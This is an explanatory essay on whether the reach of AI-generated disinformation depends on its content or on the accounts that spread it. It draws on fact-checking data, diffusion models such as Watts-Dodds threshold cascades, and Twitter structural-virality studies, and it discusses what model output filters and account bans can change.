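# Does the reach of AI-generated disinformation depend on the content or on who spreads it, and what can filtering model outputs change?

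## The question and the terms it needs

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading text, images, audio or video that someone makes with a generative AI model and spreads knowing it to be false. When the people spreading it believe it, it is usually called misinformation, and a picture that starts as disinformation can become misinformation within minutes. Fact-checkers are seeing more of both. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, found that 24% of the checks published by the British charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026 involved confirmed or suspected AI content. A year earlier the share would have been 8%. The companies that build the models try to prevent some of this by training them to refuse certain requests or by blocking what they produce. How much this helps depends partly on how false messages reach people.

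Suppose two accounts post the same AI-made picture of an event that never happened. One has 200 followers and the other has two million. If a tenth of each account's followers see the post, the first copy starts out with 20 viewers and the second with 200,000. Since the picture is the same, the gap comes from the difference in followers.

The picture could still matter, but only if its appeal led enough additional viewers to repost it that it reached many people beyond the small account's own audience, or if someone with a large following noticed it and shared it.

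On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement, a hobbyist in Spain who goes by Ian Weber had asked Google's image generator for a grainy photograph of the arrest, cropped out the visible watermark and posted the result on X, where he had 78 followers. Prominent accounts misrepresented the picture, many posts called it the first photo of Maduro in custody, and it drew millions of views, according to the AFP interview with Weber in The Star's *'Never expected this'* (2026). People who think content decides reach can point to Weber's small following, while those who think the spreader decides it can point to the prominent accounts. One case can't settle the question, and many cases could do so only if both sides measured the same things.

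### Definitions

*Reach* is the number of people who see a message. If 500 people see Weber's picture, its reach is 500, whether or not they believe it. An *impression*, which platforms usually call a view, is one showing of a message to one person. The guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a quarterly account of what Americans see on Facebook, gives the example of someone who sees the same post every morning for a week, which counts as seven views but one viewer. A post on Facebook only has to cover half the screen for a quarter of a second to count as a view. The "millions of views" in news stories about fakes are impressions, which are often the only count outsiders can get. The number of people who saw the fakes is probably smaller by some unknown factor.

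A *cascade* is one original post of a message and all the reposts that descend from it. Its size is the number of people who posted or reposted the message in that cascade. If Weber posts a picture, four people repost it from him and a fifth reposts it from one of those four, the cascade has size six. A cascade's size can be much smaller than its reach. If the account with two million followers posts the picture and nobody reposts it, the cascade has size one and 200,000 viewers.

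The *originator* is the account that first posts the message in a cascade. An *amplifier* is an account with a large audience that reposts what someone else originated. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, found the earliest copy of an AI-made video of Venezuelans celebrating Maduro's fall on a TikTok account called curiosmindusa. An X account called Wall Street Apes shared the video and got 5.3 million views. The TikTok account was the originator, as far as anyone knows, and Wall Street Apes was the amplifier. Strictly, a fresh upload on a second platform starts a second cascade, so a researcher who follows only X would record Wall Street Apes as the originator. Meta's published figures can also obscure the distinction, because Meta counts every view of a reshared post toward the original. An unknown person whose post a celebrity reshares will therefore appear to have the celebrity's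 audience.

A campaign can also have originators but no amplifier. OpenAI investigated a campaign that spread false claims about a compromise of its ChatGPT users' data. Most posts drew little or no observable engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that "authentic high-reach accounts" had picked up the claims.

*Network position* means the connections an account has before it posts anything, chiefly how many followers it has and who they are. Of two accounts with 200 followers each, the one followed by a newspaper editor is better placed. Positions are very unequal. Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, found that the top 20% of Twitter users in their sample held more than 96% of all followers and received 93% of the retweets.

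*Shareability* is the probability that a person who sees a message passes it on, with the poster and audience held fixed. If 1,000 people see a picture and five repost it, its shareability for that poster and audience is 0.5%. The definition fixes the poster and audience because people may repost a picture when a celebrity posts it but ignore it when a stranger does, and that difference is due to the poster, not the picture.

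The effect of shareability can compound as a message spreads. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, model shareability as the infectiousness of a disease and multiply it by the number of people a typical account can reach. The product, *r*, is roughly the number of further posts that each post sets off. With 100 viewers per post and a shareability of 0.5%, *r* is 0.5, and the average cascade grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which comes to two posts. At a shareability of 0.9%, *r* is 0.9 and the average is ten posts, five times as many for a picture that is not quite twice as shareable. Content could matter a great deal in this way, but only when *r* is already near one. The same proportional improvement from 0.05% to 0.09% raises the average only from 1.05 posts to 1.10. The calculation also assumes that every account has the same 100 viewers,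 when real audiences are very unequal in size.

### Reach, belief and harm

A message can reach millions of people and persuade almost none of them. An AI-made video of a cruise ship dumping human waste at sea drew more than 1.8 million views, and the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical. The opposite happens as well. A fake video of a Conservative MP announcing a defection to Reform UK got only about 2,000 views, yet the claim came up in the press and at Prime Minister's Questions. (Anyone who heard it there is missing from the 2,000, so the claim travelled further than the video.)

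Both cases come from Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, who took 112 of Full Fact's checks on AI-made or possibly AI-made content. They asked in turn whether each item was false in a way that matters, whether acting on it would have any real consequence, whether enough people believed it to bring that consequence about, and whether those people were able and motivated to act. These questions ruled out 66 items. Seventeen were not false in a way that matters, including a viral AI-made picture of Maduro in custody, because he really was in custody. Another 19 were ruled out because believing them would have no real consequence, 24 because too few people believed them, and six because the people who believed them could not or would not act.

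Twenty-two of the 112 items had a million views or more, and over half of those had little or no potential for harm on this test. These proportions should not be generalized to all AI fakes, because Full Fact picks claims that it thinks are worth checking, and audience responses are only a rough guide to belief, since people who are taken in don't always comment. But the examples are enough to show that a fake can reach many people and still have little potential for harm.

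Disinformation can sometimes do serious harm by reaching a single person. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues recall that very few South Africans in 2000 had heard of the biologist Peter Duesberg's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy, with disastrous results. Other harms require a large audience. Fooling 2,000 people would not swing a national election, for example. For harms of this kind, reach is necessary but not sufficient.

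### What else reach may depend on

Reach may depend on what the audience is waiting for, as well as on the message and the messenger. Weber recalled that everyone was "desperate to publish the first picture" of the arrest. A week earlier, the same image from the same account would presumably have spread very little, because there was less demand for it.

*Feed ranking* is the platform's automated choice of which posts each user sees. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 36.6% of views in the main Facebook feed in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 were of recommended posts from sources the viewer had no connection to. An account with 200 followers can therefore reach people beyond those followers and their friends. If the ranking system responds to how people react to a post, one post could reach more people than another because of its content, with no amplifier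 involved.

Some of the reach may also be luck. Euronews (2026) described European social media as full of misleading AI-made images of Maduro's capture after the raid, along with old footage presented as new. Public figures, including Trump and X owner Elon Musk, shared some of this material. If one image spreads much further than the others, its reach alone doesn't show whether it was better or a prominent user happened to open the app at the right time.

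### Why averages mislead

If ten posts get 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 100 and 99,600 views, the average is 10,000, though no post is anywhere near it. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth posts, is 45. If five of the ten posts are AI-made and five are not, the group with the most-viewed post averages about 20,000 views and the other averages at most 64. The difference comes almost entirely from that one post, so comparing the averages tells us almost nothing about AI.

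If a filter instead blocks five of the ten posts at random, views fall by half on average. In any single case, though, the filter removes either nearly all the views or almost none, depending on whether the big post is among the five.

Real attention has this shape, which statisticians call heavy-tailed because most items get very little and a few get far more. A review, *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022), cites an early study of YouTube in which the most popular 10% of videos received nearly 80% of the views. *Predictability of extreme events in social media* (2014) found heavy tails in the views of 16.2 million YouTube videos, in Usenet discussions and in the readership of scientific papers. More recently, *From Niche to Mainstream* (2025) found them in the number of people commenting on a post on six platforms, including Facebook and Twitter.

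Goel and colleagues followed roughly a billion repost cascades on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. The average size was 1.3 posters, and only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100. Nearly four in five random samples of 1,000 cascades would include none that large, so a researcher relying on one such sample could easily conclude that nothing ever spreads.

Even when the distribution of views has a heavy tail, the few most popular posts can make up a tiny share of what people see. The most widely seen Facebook post in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 had 38.9 million viewers, yet the top 20 posts together made up about 0.03% of all feed views, because there were so many other posts. How concentrated attention looks depends on whether one counts the top 20 posts or the top 10%.

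One way around this problem is to measure how often posts reach the tail instead of using the average. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), a study of AI-made misinformation, counts a post as viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month and type of media. A single giant post affects this measure much less than it affects an average. But the measure treats a post that barely reaches the top 1% the same as one seen by half a country, which loses important information if the largest posts do most of the damage.

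### Where someone can intervene

A false message made with AI passes several points at which somebody could get in its way.

| Point | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The AI developer | Train the model to refuse, or block its output |
| The model user's account | The developer, or whoever hosts the model | Watch for misuse and suspend the user |
| The posting account | The platform | Restrict or remove the account |
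| The feed | The platform | Rank the post lower or stop recommending it |
| The audience | Fact-checkers, journalists, teachers | Label, correct, explain |

The list adapts the four stages in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023): model design, model access, content dissemination, and belief formation. Splitting dissemination into the posting account and the feed is useful because a platform can act on one without changing the other.

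An *output filter* is any measure an AI developer uses to stop a model from producing certain content, whether by training the model to refuse or by using a classifier to block text or images. It acts at the first point, before anyone can post the content or share it with followers. In Weber's case, it would have had to act on a one-line request for a picture of Maduro "detained by American assault forces".

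Suspending a model's user is a different measure from filtering the model's outputs, though the same company often does both. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian in origin, whose operators had generated comments that appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The ban cut the operators off from ChatGPT but could not close their accounts on those five platforms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that catching misuse by account is much easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator can look across hundreds of requests while the model has to judge each one as it comes. But this requires a host who can see the requests, and there is none when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

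Once a falsehood has spread, corrections have to reach an audience separately. AFP and other agencies quickly debunked Weber's picture, with the help of an invisible watermark that his cropping had not removed, but the picture kept spreading. Weber's own reply under the post, saying that the picture was AI-made, got almost no engagement.

People have doubted the first point on the list for several years. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023, in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". Michigan Public (2024) reported that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, agreed that AI does not help propagandists overcome their main obstacle, distribution. The general argument is that a message's reach depends on who posts it, not on what it says, and that people who set out to deceive have always had plenty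 to say. An output filter would therefore withhold something they can easily get elsewhere, without changing the size of their audience.

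## Influential people or a receptive audience: the Watts-Dodds model and its critics

The idea that a few people decide what spreads is much older than social media. In the mid-twentieth century, sociologists noticed that people seemed to take their views from one another at least as much as from newspapers and radio. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, in *Personal Influence* (1955), explained this with a *two-step flow*, in which ideas pass from the media to a minority of "opinion leaders", and from them to everyone else. Two years later, the review *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* concluded that research had largely corroborated the hypothesis, while refining it considerably.

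An opinion leader in this sense might be the colleague whom everyone asks before buying a car, rather than a celebrity. Over the following decades, the two-step flow gave rise to a stronger claim, that a minority of people who influence exceptionally many of their peers play an important part in forming public opinion. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, call this the *influentials hypothesis*. Marketers liked the idea because it suggested a cheap strategy of finding the influentials, persuading them, and letting them persuade the rest. If the same were true of falsehoods online, the reach of a fake would depend a great deal on who picked it up and rather less on what it showed.

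Duncan Watts, a sociologist, and Peter Dodds, a mathematician, thought the hypothesis was incomplete because someone can sway a dozen friends without affecting the country if those friends don't pass anything on. The typical growth curve of a new product, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, doesn't prove that opinion leaders drove it either, because a standard marketing model produces the same curve in a population where everyone is identical. So Watts and Dodds simulated how influence spreads to see when influentials would make a difference.

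### How the simulation works

Each run begins with 10,000 simulated people, none of whom has yet adopted the product or opinion or, in our case, reposted the message. The program picks each person's contacts at random, and the number of contacts varies only modestly around an average. A contact is someone whose choices the person can influence on the issue at hand, which excludes most acquaintances. The influentials are the 10% of people with the most contacts.

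The program then makes one randomly chosen person adopt. Everyone else follows a *threshold rule*, adopting once a certain fraction of their contacts have. The run ends when nobody else changes, and the number of adopters is the size of the cascade. Watts and Dodds repeated this many times, with a new population and network each time, and compared cascades started by influentials with those started by average people. They called a cascade "global" if it passed 1,000 people.

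Their main example uses a threshold of 0.18. Someone with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, because 1/5 is 0.20. Someone with six contacts needs two of them to adopt first, because 1/6 is only about 0.17. The more contacts people have, the less each one influences them, so well-connected people are hard to sway.

Even without a network, threshold models can produce very different outcomes from almost identical groups. Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, retell an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter about a crowd on the brink of a riot. One person will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on, until everyone is rioting. If the person who needed to see three rioters needs to see four instead, the riot stops at three people.

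A cascade that starts from one person on a network can at first spread only through people who will adopt after a single contact has. Watts and Dodds call them *early adopters*. At a threshold of 0.18, they are the people with five contacts or fewer. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) worked out when there are enough of them for a cascade to spread widely.

Let *z* be the average number of contacts and *p*ₖ the share of people who have exactly *k*. Start from an adopter and follow a random link to one of that person's contacts. People with many contacts sit at the end of more links, so the chance of arriving at someone with *k* contacts is *k* × *p*ₖ / *z*. If *k* is five or less, this person adopts and has *k* − 1 other contacts to try. Multiplying and adding up gives

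*r* = (2 × 1 × *p*₂ + 3 × 2 × *p*₃ + 4 × 3 × *p*₄ + 5 × 4 × *p*₅) / *z*

This *r* works like the *r* in the disease model of the previous section. It is roughly the number of further early adopters that each early adopter sets off. When *r* is above one, the early adopters form a connected cluster that runs through the whole population, and a single person can set off a global cascade. When it is below one, cascades die out near where they started. The table gives *r* calculated from Watts's formula for random networks.

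| Threshold | Most contacts an early adopter can have | *r* with 0.8 contacts on average | With 3 | With 5 | With 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.80 | 2.90 | 3.81 | 2.51 |
| 0.18 | 5 | 0.79 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.22 | 4 | 0.76 | 1.27 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 0.26 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.18, *r* is above one only if people average between about one and just under six contacts. Watts calls this range the *cascade window*. Below it, almost everyone is easy to tip, but they have too few links to each other for a cascade to spread. Above it, most people have so many contacts that one adopter isn't enough to tip them.

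Inside the window, a cascade that spreads through the early adopters usually reaches nearly everyone else connected to the network, because even people who are hard to persuade then have several contacts who have adopted. The size of a successful cascade therefore depends on the network as a whole and hardly at all on the person who started it.

### What Watts and Dodds found

When the average person directly influences three others, an influential directly influences about six. Yet the cascades that influentials started were barely larger than average.

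Another of Watts's formulas explains why. If a share *S* of the population belongs to the main cluster of early adopters, a starter with *k* contacts has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *S*)ᵏ of having at least one contact in that cluster. With three contacts on average and a threshold of 0.18, *S* is about 80%. The probability is then 99.2% for a starter with three contacts and 99.99% for one with six, so the extra contacts add almost nothing. Near the edges of the window, *S* is tiny. If it is 1%, the probabilities are 3.0% and 5.9%, and doubling the contacts nearly doubles the chance of a global cascade.

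The simulations showed much the same pattern. Influentials had a clear advantage only near the edges of the window, and the advantage was only in a narrow band near the upper edge more than proportional to the number of people they influenced directly. Watts and Dodds concluded that large cascades mostly come from "easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people". They compared the person who starts a cascade to the spark that starts a forest fire, since any spark can start a large fire if the forest is dry.

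In the Watts-Dodds model, the people who pass on a successful message early are often ordinary members of the population who were in the right place. Their early role doesn't show that they caused the message's success, because one can always find such people after a message has spread.

Under the threshold rule, influentials seldom help spread other people's cascades by joining early, because they have too many contacts for one adopter to tip them. Early adopters had more influence than the average person in sparse networks and less in dense ones, but in both they had less than the typical influential.

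An obvious objection is that the influentials in this model aren't very influential. When people have three contacts on average, the best-connected person in a typical network influences only 12 others. Watts and Dodds also tried a much more unequal network with the same average, in which the best-connected person influences 119. They call such people *hyperinfluentials*. At the lower edge of the window, the top 10% in this network started cascades more than ten times as large as average, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as the average person did.

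This is the study's best result for the influentials hypothesis. But because so many of the links went to a few people, the early adopters had fewer contacts to pass anything on to, and the window became slightly narrower. On average, even the influentials in the unequal network started smaller cascades than ordinary people did in the more equal one.

Random networks also leave out families, workplaces and circles of friends. When Watts and Dodds added such groups to their model, global cascades became possible over a wider range of densities, but influentials mostly became less important. When most of people's contacts were inside their own group, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average people did, because they tended to belong to groups full of other influentials, who were hard to persuade.

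In their 2009 chapter, Watts and Dodds also started cascades with ten people at once. They found that ten members of one close-knit group could set off a cascade even in networks where the average number of contacts was about ten times the limit for a single early adopter. The members have contacts in common, and someone who sees several of them adopt may do the same when seeing one would not have been enough. Ten fake accounts run by a propagandist would get this benefit only if real people in the same circle paid attention to several of them.

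The last variation replaced the threshold rule with a disease rule, in which each exposure carries a fixed chance of infection regardless of what a person's other contacts are doing. Well-connected people are then easier to influence, because they have more chances to be infected. The upper edge of the window disappears, and denser networks always produce larger and more frequent cascades. Influentials still made little difference as starters, this time because average people started large cascades too.

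Under the disease rule, hyperinfluentials played a different role. In sparse networks, they dominated the first two rounds of adoption after the starter, which makes them the model's closest equivalent to an amplifier.

So it matters which rule describes reposting. Watts and Dodds cite some evidence for thresholds, including an analysis of how American farmers took up hybrid corn and a laboratory experiment in which people trying to anticipate the majority choice of a group of 24 followed roughly a one-half threshold. But switching to a new crop is an expensive decision, while reposting a picture takes one tap, so the disease rule is probably the better approximation for most reposts. People may still want to see others go first before they share something that could embarrass them.

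### Where content enters the model

In Watts and Dodds's 2007 model, the threshold can reflect the message as well as the audience. They say that different average thresholds correspond to innovations that are "more or less appealing", or alternatively to populations that are more or less willing to try new things. An appealing message has a low threshold because people need little encouragement from others to pass it on. The 2007 result therefore doesn't mean that only the audience matters, though people sometimes read it that way.

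Content is therefore represented in the model by the threshold, and its effect can be very large. In the table's column for an average of three contacts, *r* is 1.27 at a threshold of 0.22, so global cascades are possible. For a slightly less appealing message, with a threshold of 0.26, *r* is 0.60 and global cascades aren't possible, however well connected the starter is. Changing the average number of contacts wouldn't make them possible, because *r* never exceeds 0.84 at this threshold in a random network of this kind.

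The same kind of change has much less effect at lower thresholds. When people have three contacts on average, cutting the threshold from 0.18 to 0.12 raises *r* from 1.94 to 2.90, but the cascade was already likely to reach almost everyone, so it can't grow much. In this model, appeal affects whether a large cascade can happen more than how large it gets.

Watts and Dodds's experiment can't show that a message's appeal is unimportant, because it holds appeal fixed and varies who starts the spread. They found that their conclusions were largely independent of the threshold, but those conclusions compare influentials with average people, and a higher threshold reduces the reach of both.

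A recent experiment suggests how much the response to one sharer can depend on a post's wording. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies Watts's condition to simulated users run by large language models. The researchers measured how likely a simulated user who followed two accounts was to share a post after one of them had shared it. The probability was 0.41 for "Migration must be limited", 0.04 for "Migration must be stopped", and 1.00 for a post about everybody having the right to own a gun.

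When agents followed 20 accounts, the four posts had much more similar thresholds, between 0.28 and 0.34. Differences in content mattered most among agents who had seen only one other account share the post, which is where a cascade is most fragile. The agents are language models, which may react to wording in ways that people don't. Still, the experiment shows that the threshold needn't be a fixed trait of an audience, since the same kind of agent responded very differently to two posts that differ by one word.

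The model uses a single threshold to represent both a story's appeal and its audience's receptiveness. When a false story spreads widely in the model, we can infer that the threshold was low enough, but not whether the story was appealing or the audience credulous. A low threshold also doesn't guarantee wide spread. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) points out that a population can contain many easily influenced people and still not sustain a large cascade if the network doesn't connect them well enough.

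### Who is missing from the model

Watts and Dodds deliberately left out the people most readily called "influencers" today. The influentials hypothesis is about personal influence, so they excluded media personalities, whose influence travels through organized media, and treated the effect of someone like Oprah Winfrey on public opinion as a separate subject. They also excluded bloggers with large followings, because a blogger is closer to a newspaper columnist than to a trusted friend. They regarded hyperinfluentials as more a theoretical possibility than a reality, and knew of no study in which anyone had directly influenced more than 100 others.

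That was a reasonable choice for a study of word of mouth, but the model doesn't describe an account with two million followers. The best-connected hyperinfluential in the simulation influences 119 of 10,000 people. A global cascade has to exceed 1,000 people, so most of them must get the message from someone other than the person who started it. Online, an account with millions of followers can easily reach most of a post's viewers directly.

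The simulation also counts adopters, not viewers, so a post that many people see but nobody shares is a complete failure in the model. This matters because Goel and colleagues' Twitter data showed that most real cascades are tiny. If much of the attention on a platform comes from large accounts posting directly to their followers, a theory of who can start a long chain of sharing only partly explains whose posts get seen.

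The 2007 study is therefore weak evidence against the claim that reach depends on who posts. It does count against the narrower claim that a message must start with a well-connected person to spread from friend to friend. The hobbyist in Spain with 78 followers fits that result well enough, but the prominent accounts that spread the Maduro picture belong to the kind of people Watts and Dodds left out of their study.

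### Hubs and cores

Some marketing researchers have defended a role for *hubs*, people with very many social ties, by dividing them into two types. Innovative hubs adopt early and speed up a product's growth, but most people don't trust their taste, so they have less effect on how many people eventually buy it. Follower hubs adopt later and do little to speed growth, but they bring in the main market. This distinction assumes that a recommendation carries more weight from some people than from others, so it can't arise in the threshold model, which counts every contact equally. The distinction suggests that an account's reputation with a particular audience may affect the spread of online falsehoods, as well as its number of followers.

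The number of contacts a person has may also be the wrong measure of influence. In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010) simulated outbreaks on real networks, including the friendships of 3.4 million members of the blogging site LiveJournal and the contacts between patients in Swedish hospitals. They found that the best spreaders were the people in the network's core, almost regardless of how many contacts they had.

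To find the core, they stripped the network in layers, called shells. They removed everyone with only one contact, then anyone whom this left with one contact or none, and repeated this until everyone remaining had at least two. The people removed made up the first shell. The second shell came from doing the same with two contacts, the third with three, and so on. A hub with 50 contacts, 49 of whom know nobody else, falls in the first shell, because removing those 49 leaves the hub with one contact. Someone with only four contacts lasts until the fourth shell if those four also know one another.

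The 2007 simulations could not have separated the effect of a central position from that of having many contacts. When Kitsak and colleagues rewired a real network at random, keeping everyone's number of contacts the same, all the hubs ended up in the core. The basic Watts-Dodds network is random in the same way, so the people with the most contacts are also the most central. In real networks, hubs can sit outside the core, and a study that sorts people only by their number of contacts will underrate the importance of position.

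Kitsak and colleagues assumed that messages spread like a disease, with each contact having a small chance of passing the infection on. They kept that chance low because, when it is high, the infection reaches almost the whole network wherever it starts, and the role of individual people "is no longer important". If the chance of infection stands for shareability, their result fits the threshold model better than it first appears to. The network position of the person who starts a message would then matter most when the message is moderately contagious, because position makes little difference if almost everyone passes it on or nobody does.

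When outbreaks started from several people instead of one, choosing hubs worked better than choosing core members, who tend to be linked to each other, so their outbreaks overlap. It worked best when none of the chosen hubs were directly linked. Later simulations in *Spreaders in the Network SIR Model* (2012) confirmed that core members spread infections well, but found that choosing people by eigenvector centrality, which is higher for those whose contacts are themselves well connected, generally worked better.

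### An experiment with real people

All of this work simulates the spreading. Aral and Walker's *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (2012) instead tested personal influence on Facebook, using an app for sharing opinions about films. When a user did something such as rating a film, the app automatically notified a random selection of their friends. Over 44 days, the app sent 41,686 notifications on behalf of 7,730 users, who together had 1.3 million friends, and 976 of those friends adopted the app.

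Friends tend to have similar tastes, so two of them may install the same app without either influencing the other. This problem undermines most research on influence, but Aral and Walker avoided it by randomizing which friends received a notification. The friends who got one differed from those who didn't only by chance, so the researchers could estimate how much a notification raised the rate of adoption, and how this effect varied with the age, sex and relationship status of the sender and the recipient.

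Both sides of the relationship mattered. Users over 31 were 51% more influential than those under 18, for example, while people who were engaged were 53% more susceptible than single people. Influential people tended not to be susceptible, and almost nobody was both. This agrees with the threshold model, where the people with the most influence are the hardest to tip, and goes against the disease model, where they are the easiest. (The agreement is only partial, since influence in the model comes from having many contacts, while in the experiment it means persuading a given friend.)

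Influential people's friends, however, were about as susceptible as anyone else's, so their influence was not simply due to an easy audience. Influential people also tended to be friends with each other. That could multiply their effect, but it could also stall a cascade, because influential people are hard to persuade. Watts and Dodds had seen cascades stall this way in their grouped networks, and Aral and Walker said they couldn't predict which effect would be stronger without more evidence.

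Aral and Walker put identical information in every notification so that differences in the message wouldn't distort their estimates of influence, and they suggested that future experiments study message content. They also warned that people who are influential about a film app may not be influential about other things. Their experiment is good evidence that the sender and the recipient both matter when the message is the same, but it can't show how much either matters compared with the message.

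### When a message also arrives from outside

Most of these models share an assumption that is clearly false of news. In them, people hear about something only from their contacts. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, asked what happens if people can also hear about it elsewhere. At each step of their simulation, the probability that a person adopts is

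α + β × (the fraction of the person's contacts who have adopted)

Here β is the strength of word of mouth, and α is the strength of influence from outside the network, such as advertising or the mass media. Rossman and Fisher started each run with either a random person or the most central one, meaning the person who lies on the largest number of shortest paths between others. They then measured how long half the network took to adopt.

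With no outside influence, starting with the most central person was more than twice as fast in their main artificial network. In networks built from real emails, the advantage was around tenfold. Most of it disappeared when they added a little advertising. They measured α against the level at which advertising would saturate the network within 100 steps in half of the trials. At 0.26% of that level, most of the advantage was gone, and above 3% almost none was left. The same happened in a network of over 500,000 Twitter users linked by retweets and mentions.

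Advertising reduces the advantage of starting with a central person because it keeps creating new starting points. A central person can spare the message a slow beginning in a remote part of the network, but so can a few people elsewhere who adopt after seeing an advertisement. This result is about speed, since nobody in the model has a reason to refuse forever. It doesn't show whether a central starter could rescue a message that would otherwise have died out, which is where Watts and Dodds found that influentials mattered most. Speed can still be important for a falsehood, for example if it appears the day before an election.

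Rossman and Fisher conclude that marketers should advertise widely instead of looking for the perfect first customer. Applied to social media, their conclusion makes the originator's position in the network less important, but not the amplifier's. An account that shows a picture to 200,000 followers at once is more like their advertising than like a first customer at the center of a network, because it reaches people who would never have seen the picture through a chain of friends. Feed ranking could have the same effect.

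## Broadcast or person-to-person spread: structural virality

A picture can collect 10,000 reposts because a celebrity showed it to millions of followers, or because it passed from friend to friend through thousands of small accounts. The first pattern is a *broadcast*, in which many people get a message directly from one account. The second is viral spread in the strict sense, although people tend to call any popular post viral. If popular posts mostly spread by broadcast, a propagandist needs a large audience or has to get someone who has one to share the message. But a message that ordinary people like to pass on could spread widely wherever it starts if popular posts mostly travel through long chains.

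Neither the number of reposts nor the speed of growth shows whether a message spread by broadcast or from person to person. In Goel and colleagues' sample of Twitter cascades, the one closest to a pure broadcast and the most chain-like one had growth curves of almost the same shape. Telling them apart requires knowing who got the message from whom.

### Measuring the shape of a cascade

Imagine a cascade as a tree, with a line joining each person who reposted the message to the person they got it from. The distance between two people is the number of lines on the path between them. *Structural virality* is the average distance between all pairs:

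ν = (1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *n* is the number of people who posted the message, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between person *i* and person *j*. Goel and colleagues took the measure from mathematical chemistry, where it is called the Wiener index.

Suppose again that Weber posts a picture, four people repost it from him, and a fifth reposts it from one of those four. These six people make 15 pairs, and the distances within the pairs add up to 28, so the structural virality is 28/15, or 1.87. It would be 1.67 if all five had reposted from Weber directly, and 2.33 if each had reposted from the person before.

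The gap widens in larger cascades. If 100 people all repost from one originator, 100 pairs are one step apart and the other 4,950 are two steps apart, so the average distance is 1.98 steps. The average for a pure broadcast stays below 2 at any size. If the same 101 people form a single chain, the average is 34.

Depth, the length of the longest chain, is a simpler measure, but one stray chain can make a broadcast look deep. The average number of steps from the originator is also flawed because it depends on where the message started. The table compares the three measures for cascades of 101 people.

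| How the message spreads | Depth | Average steps from originator | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people repost from the originator | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| One person reposts from the originator, and 99 repost from that person | 2 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| 90 people repost from the originator, and ten more form a chain | 10 | 1.44 | 2.81 |
| The message passes along ten people to an eleventh, from whom 90 repost | 11 | 10.35 | 2.81 |
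| A single chain | 100 | 50 | 34 |

The third and fourth cascades are the same tree with different starting points. In both, most reposts come directly from one account, and structural virality is low. By contrast, if every post leads to two more for six generations, the depth is only 6 but the structural virality is 8.4.

Structural virality can also be misleading, because two large broadcasts joined by a long chain get a high score even though most people got the message from one of two accounts. Goel and colleagues acknowledged this and tried three other measures, including the share of reposts that came directly from a single account. All three ranked the cascades in a similar order and led to essentially the same conclusions.

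### A billion cascades on Twitter

Goel and colleagues collected tweets from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to popular news, video, image and petition sites. The links led to about 622 million different items.

The researchers then worked out who got each link from whom. Twitter credits every retweet to the original tweet, so if a message passed from person to person through ten people, the raw data look as if everyone got it from the first. For each person who posted a link, the researchers checked whether anyone that person followed had posted it earlier. If nobody had, they counted the post as the start of a new cascade. If somebody had, they normally identified the source from the credit in the tweet. When there was no credit, they chose the followed account that had posted the link most recently.

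Three quarters of posts credited a source. The researchers tested the rule for the rest on official retweets, where they were fairly sure of the source, and it was right 79% of the time, which puts overall accuracy at about 95%. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that such reconstructions depend on many assumptions and that the potential error grows with the size of the cascade. The errors here probably make chains look too long, because the rule always picks the latest possible source, so they are unlikely to explain a finding that chains are short.

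About 99% of all posts came from people who started a cascade or reposted directly from someone who had. Goldstein, Watts and Goel had already found a similar pattern in seven online settings, including networked games and communications platforms (*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, 2012). Most cascades consist of one or two people, so the pattern may not hold for the rare large ones. Goel and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 219,855 cascades with at least 100 posters.

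Cascades of 100 to 1,000 people came in almost every shape, with structural virality ranging from about 2 to at least 34. There was no sharp divide between posts that had gone viral and posts that hadn't, though one would expect such a divide if a message had to pass a tipping point to become popular.

However, the typical large cascade was close to a broadcast. For images and videos, median structural virality was below 3 even among cascades with at least 10,000 reposts. For news, the median was about 3 at 100 reposts and just under 8 at 3,000. For petitions, it was between 7 and 8 at every size, which is about the value for a branching tree of three or four generations.

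Larger cascades were hardly more viral than smaller ones. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and practically zero for images and videos. Goel and colleagues concluded that if any one feature is consistently related to popularity, it is the size of the largest broadcast. They suspected that petitions are different because few accounts with huge followings post them, while celebrities often post pictures and videos.

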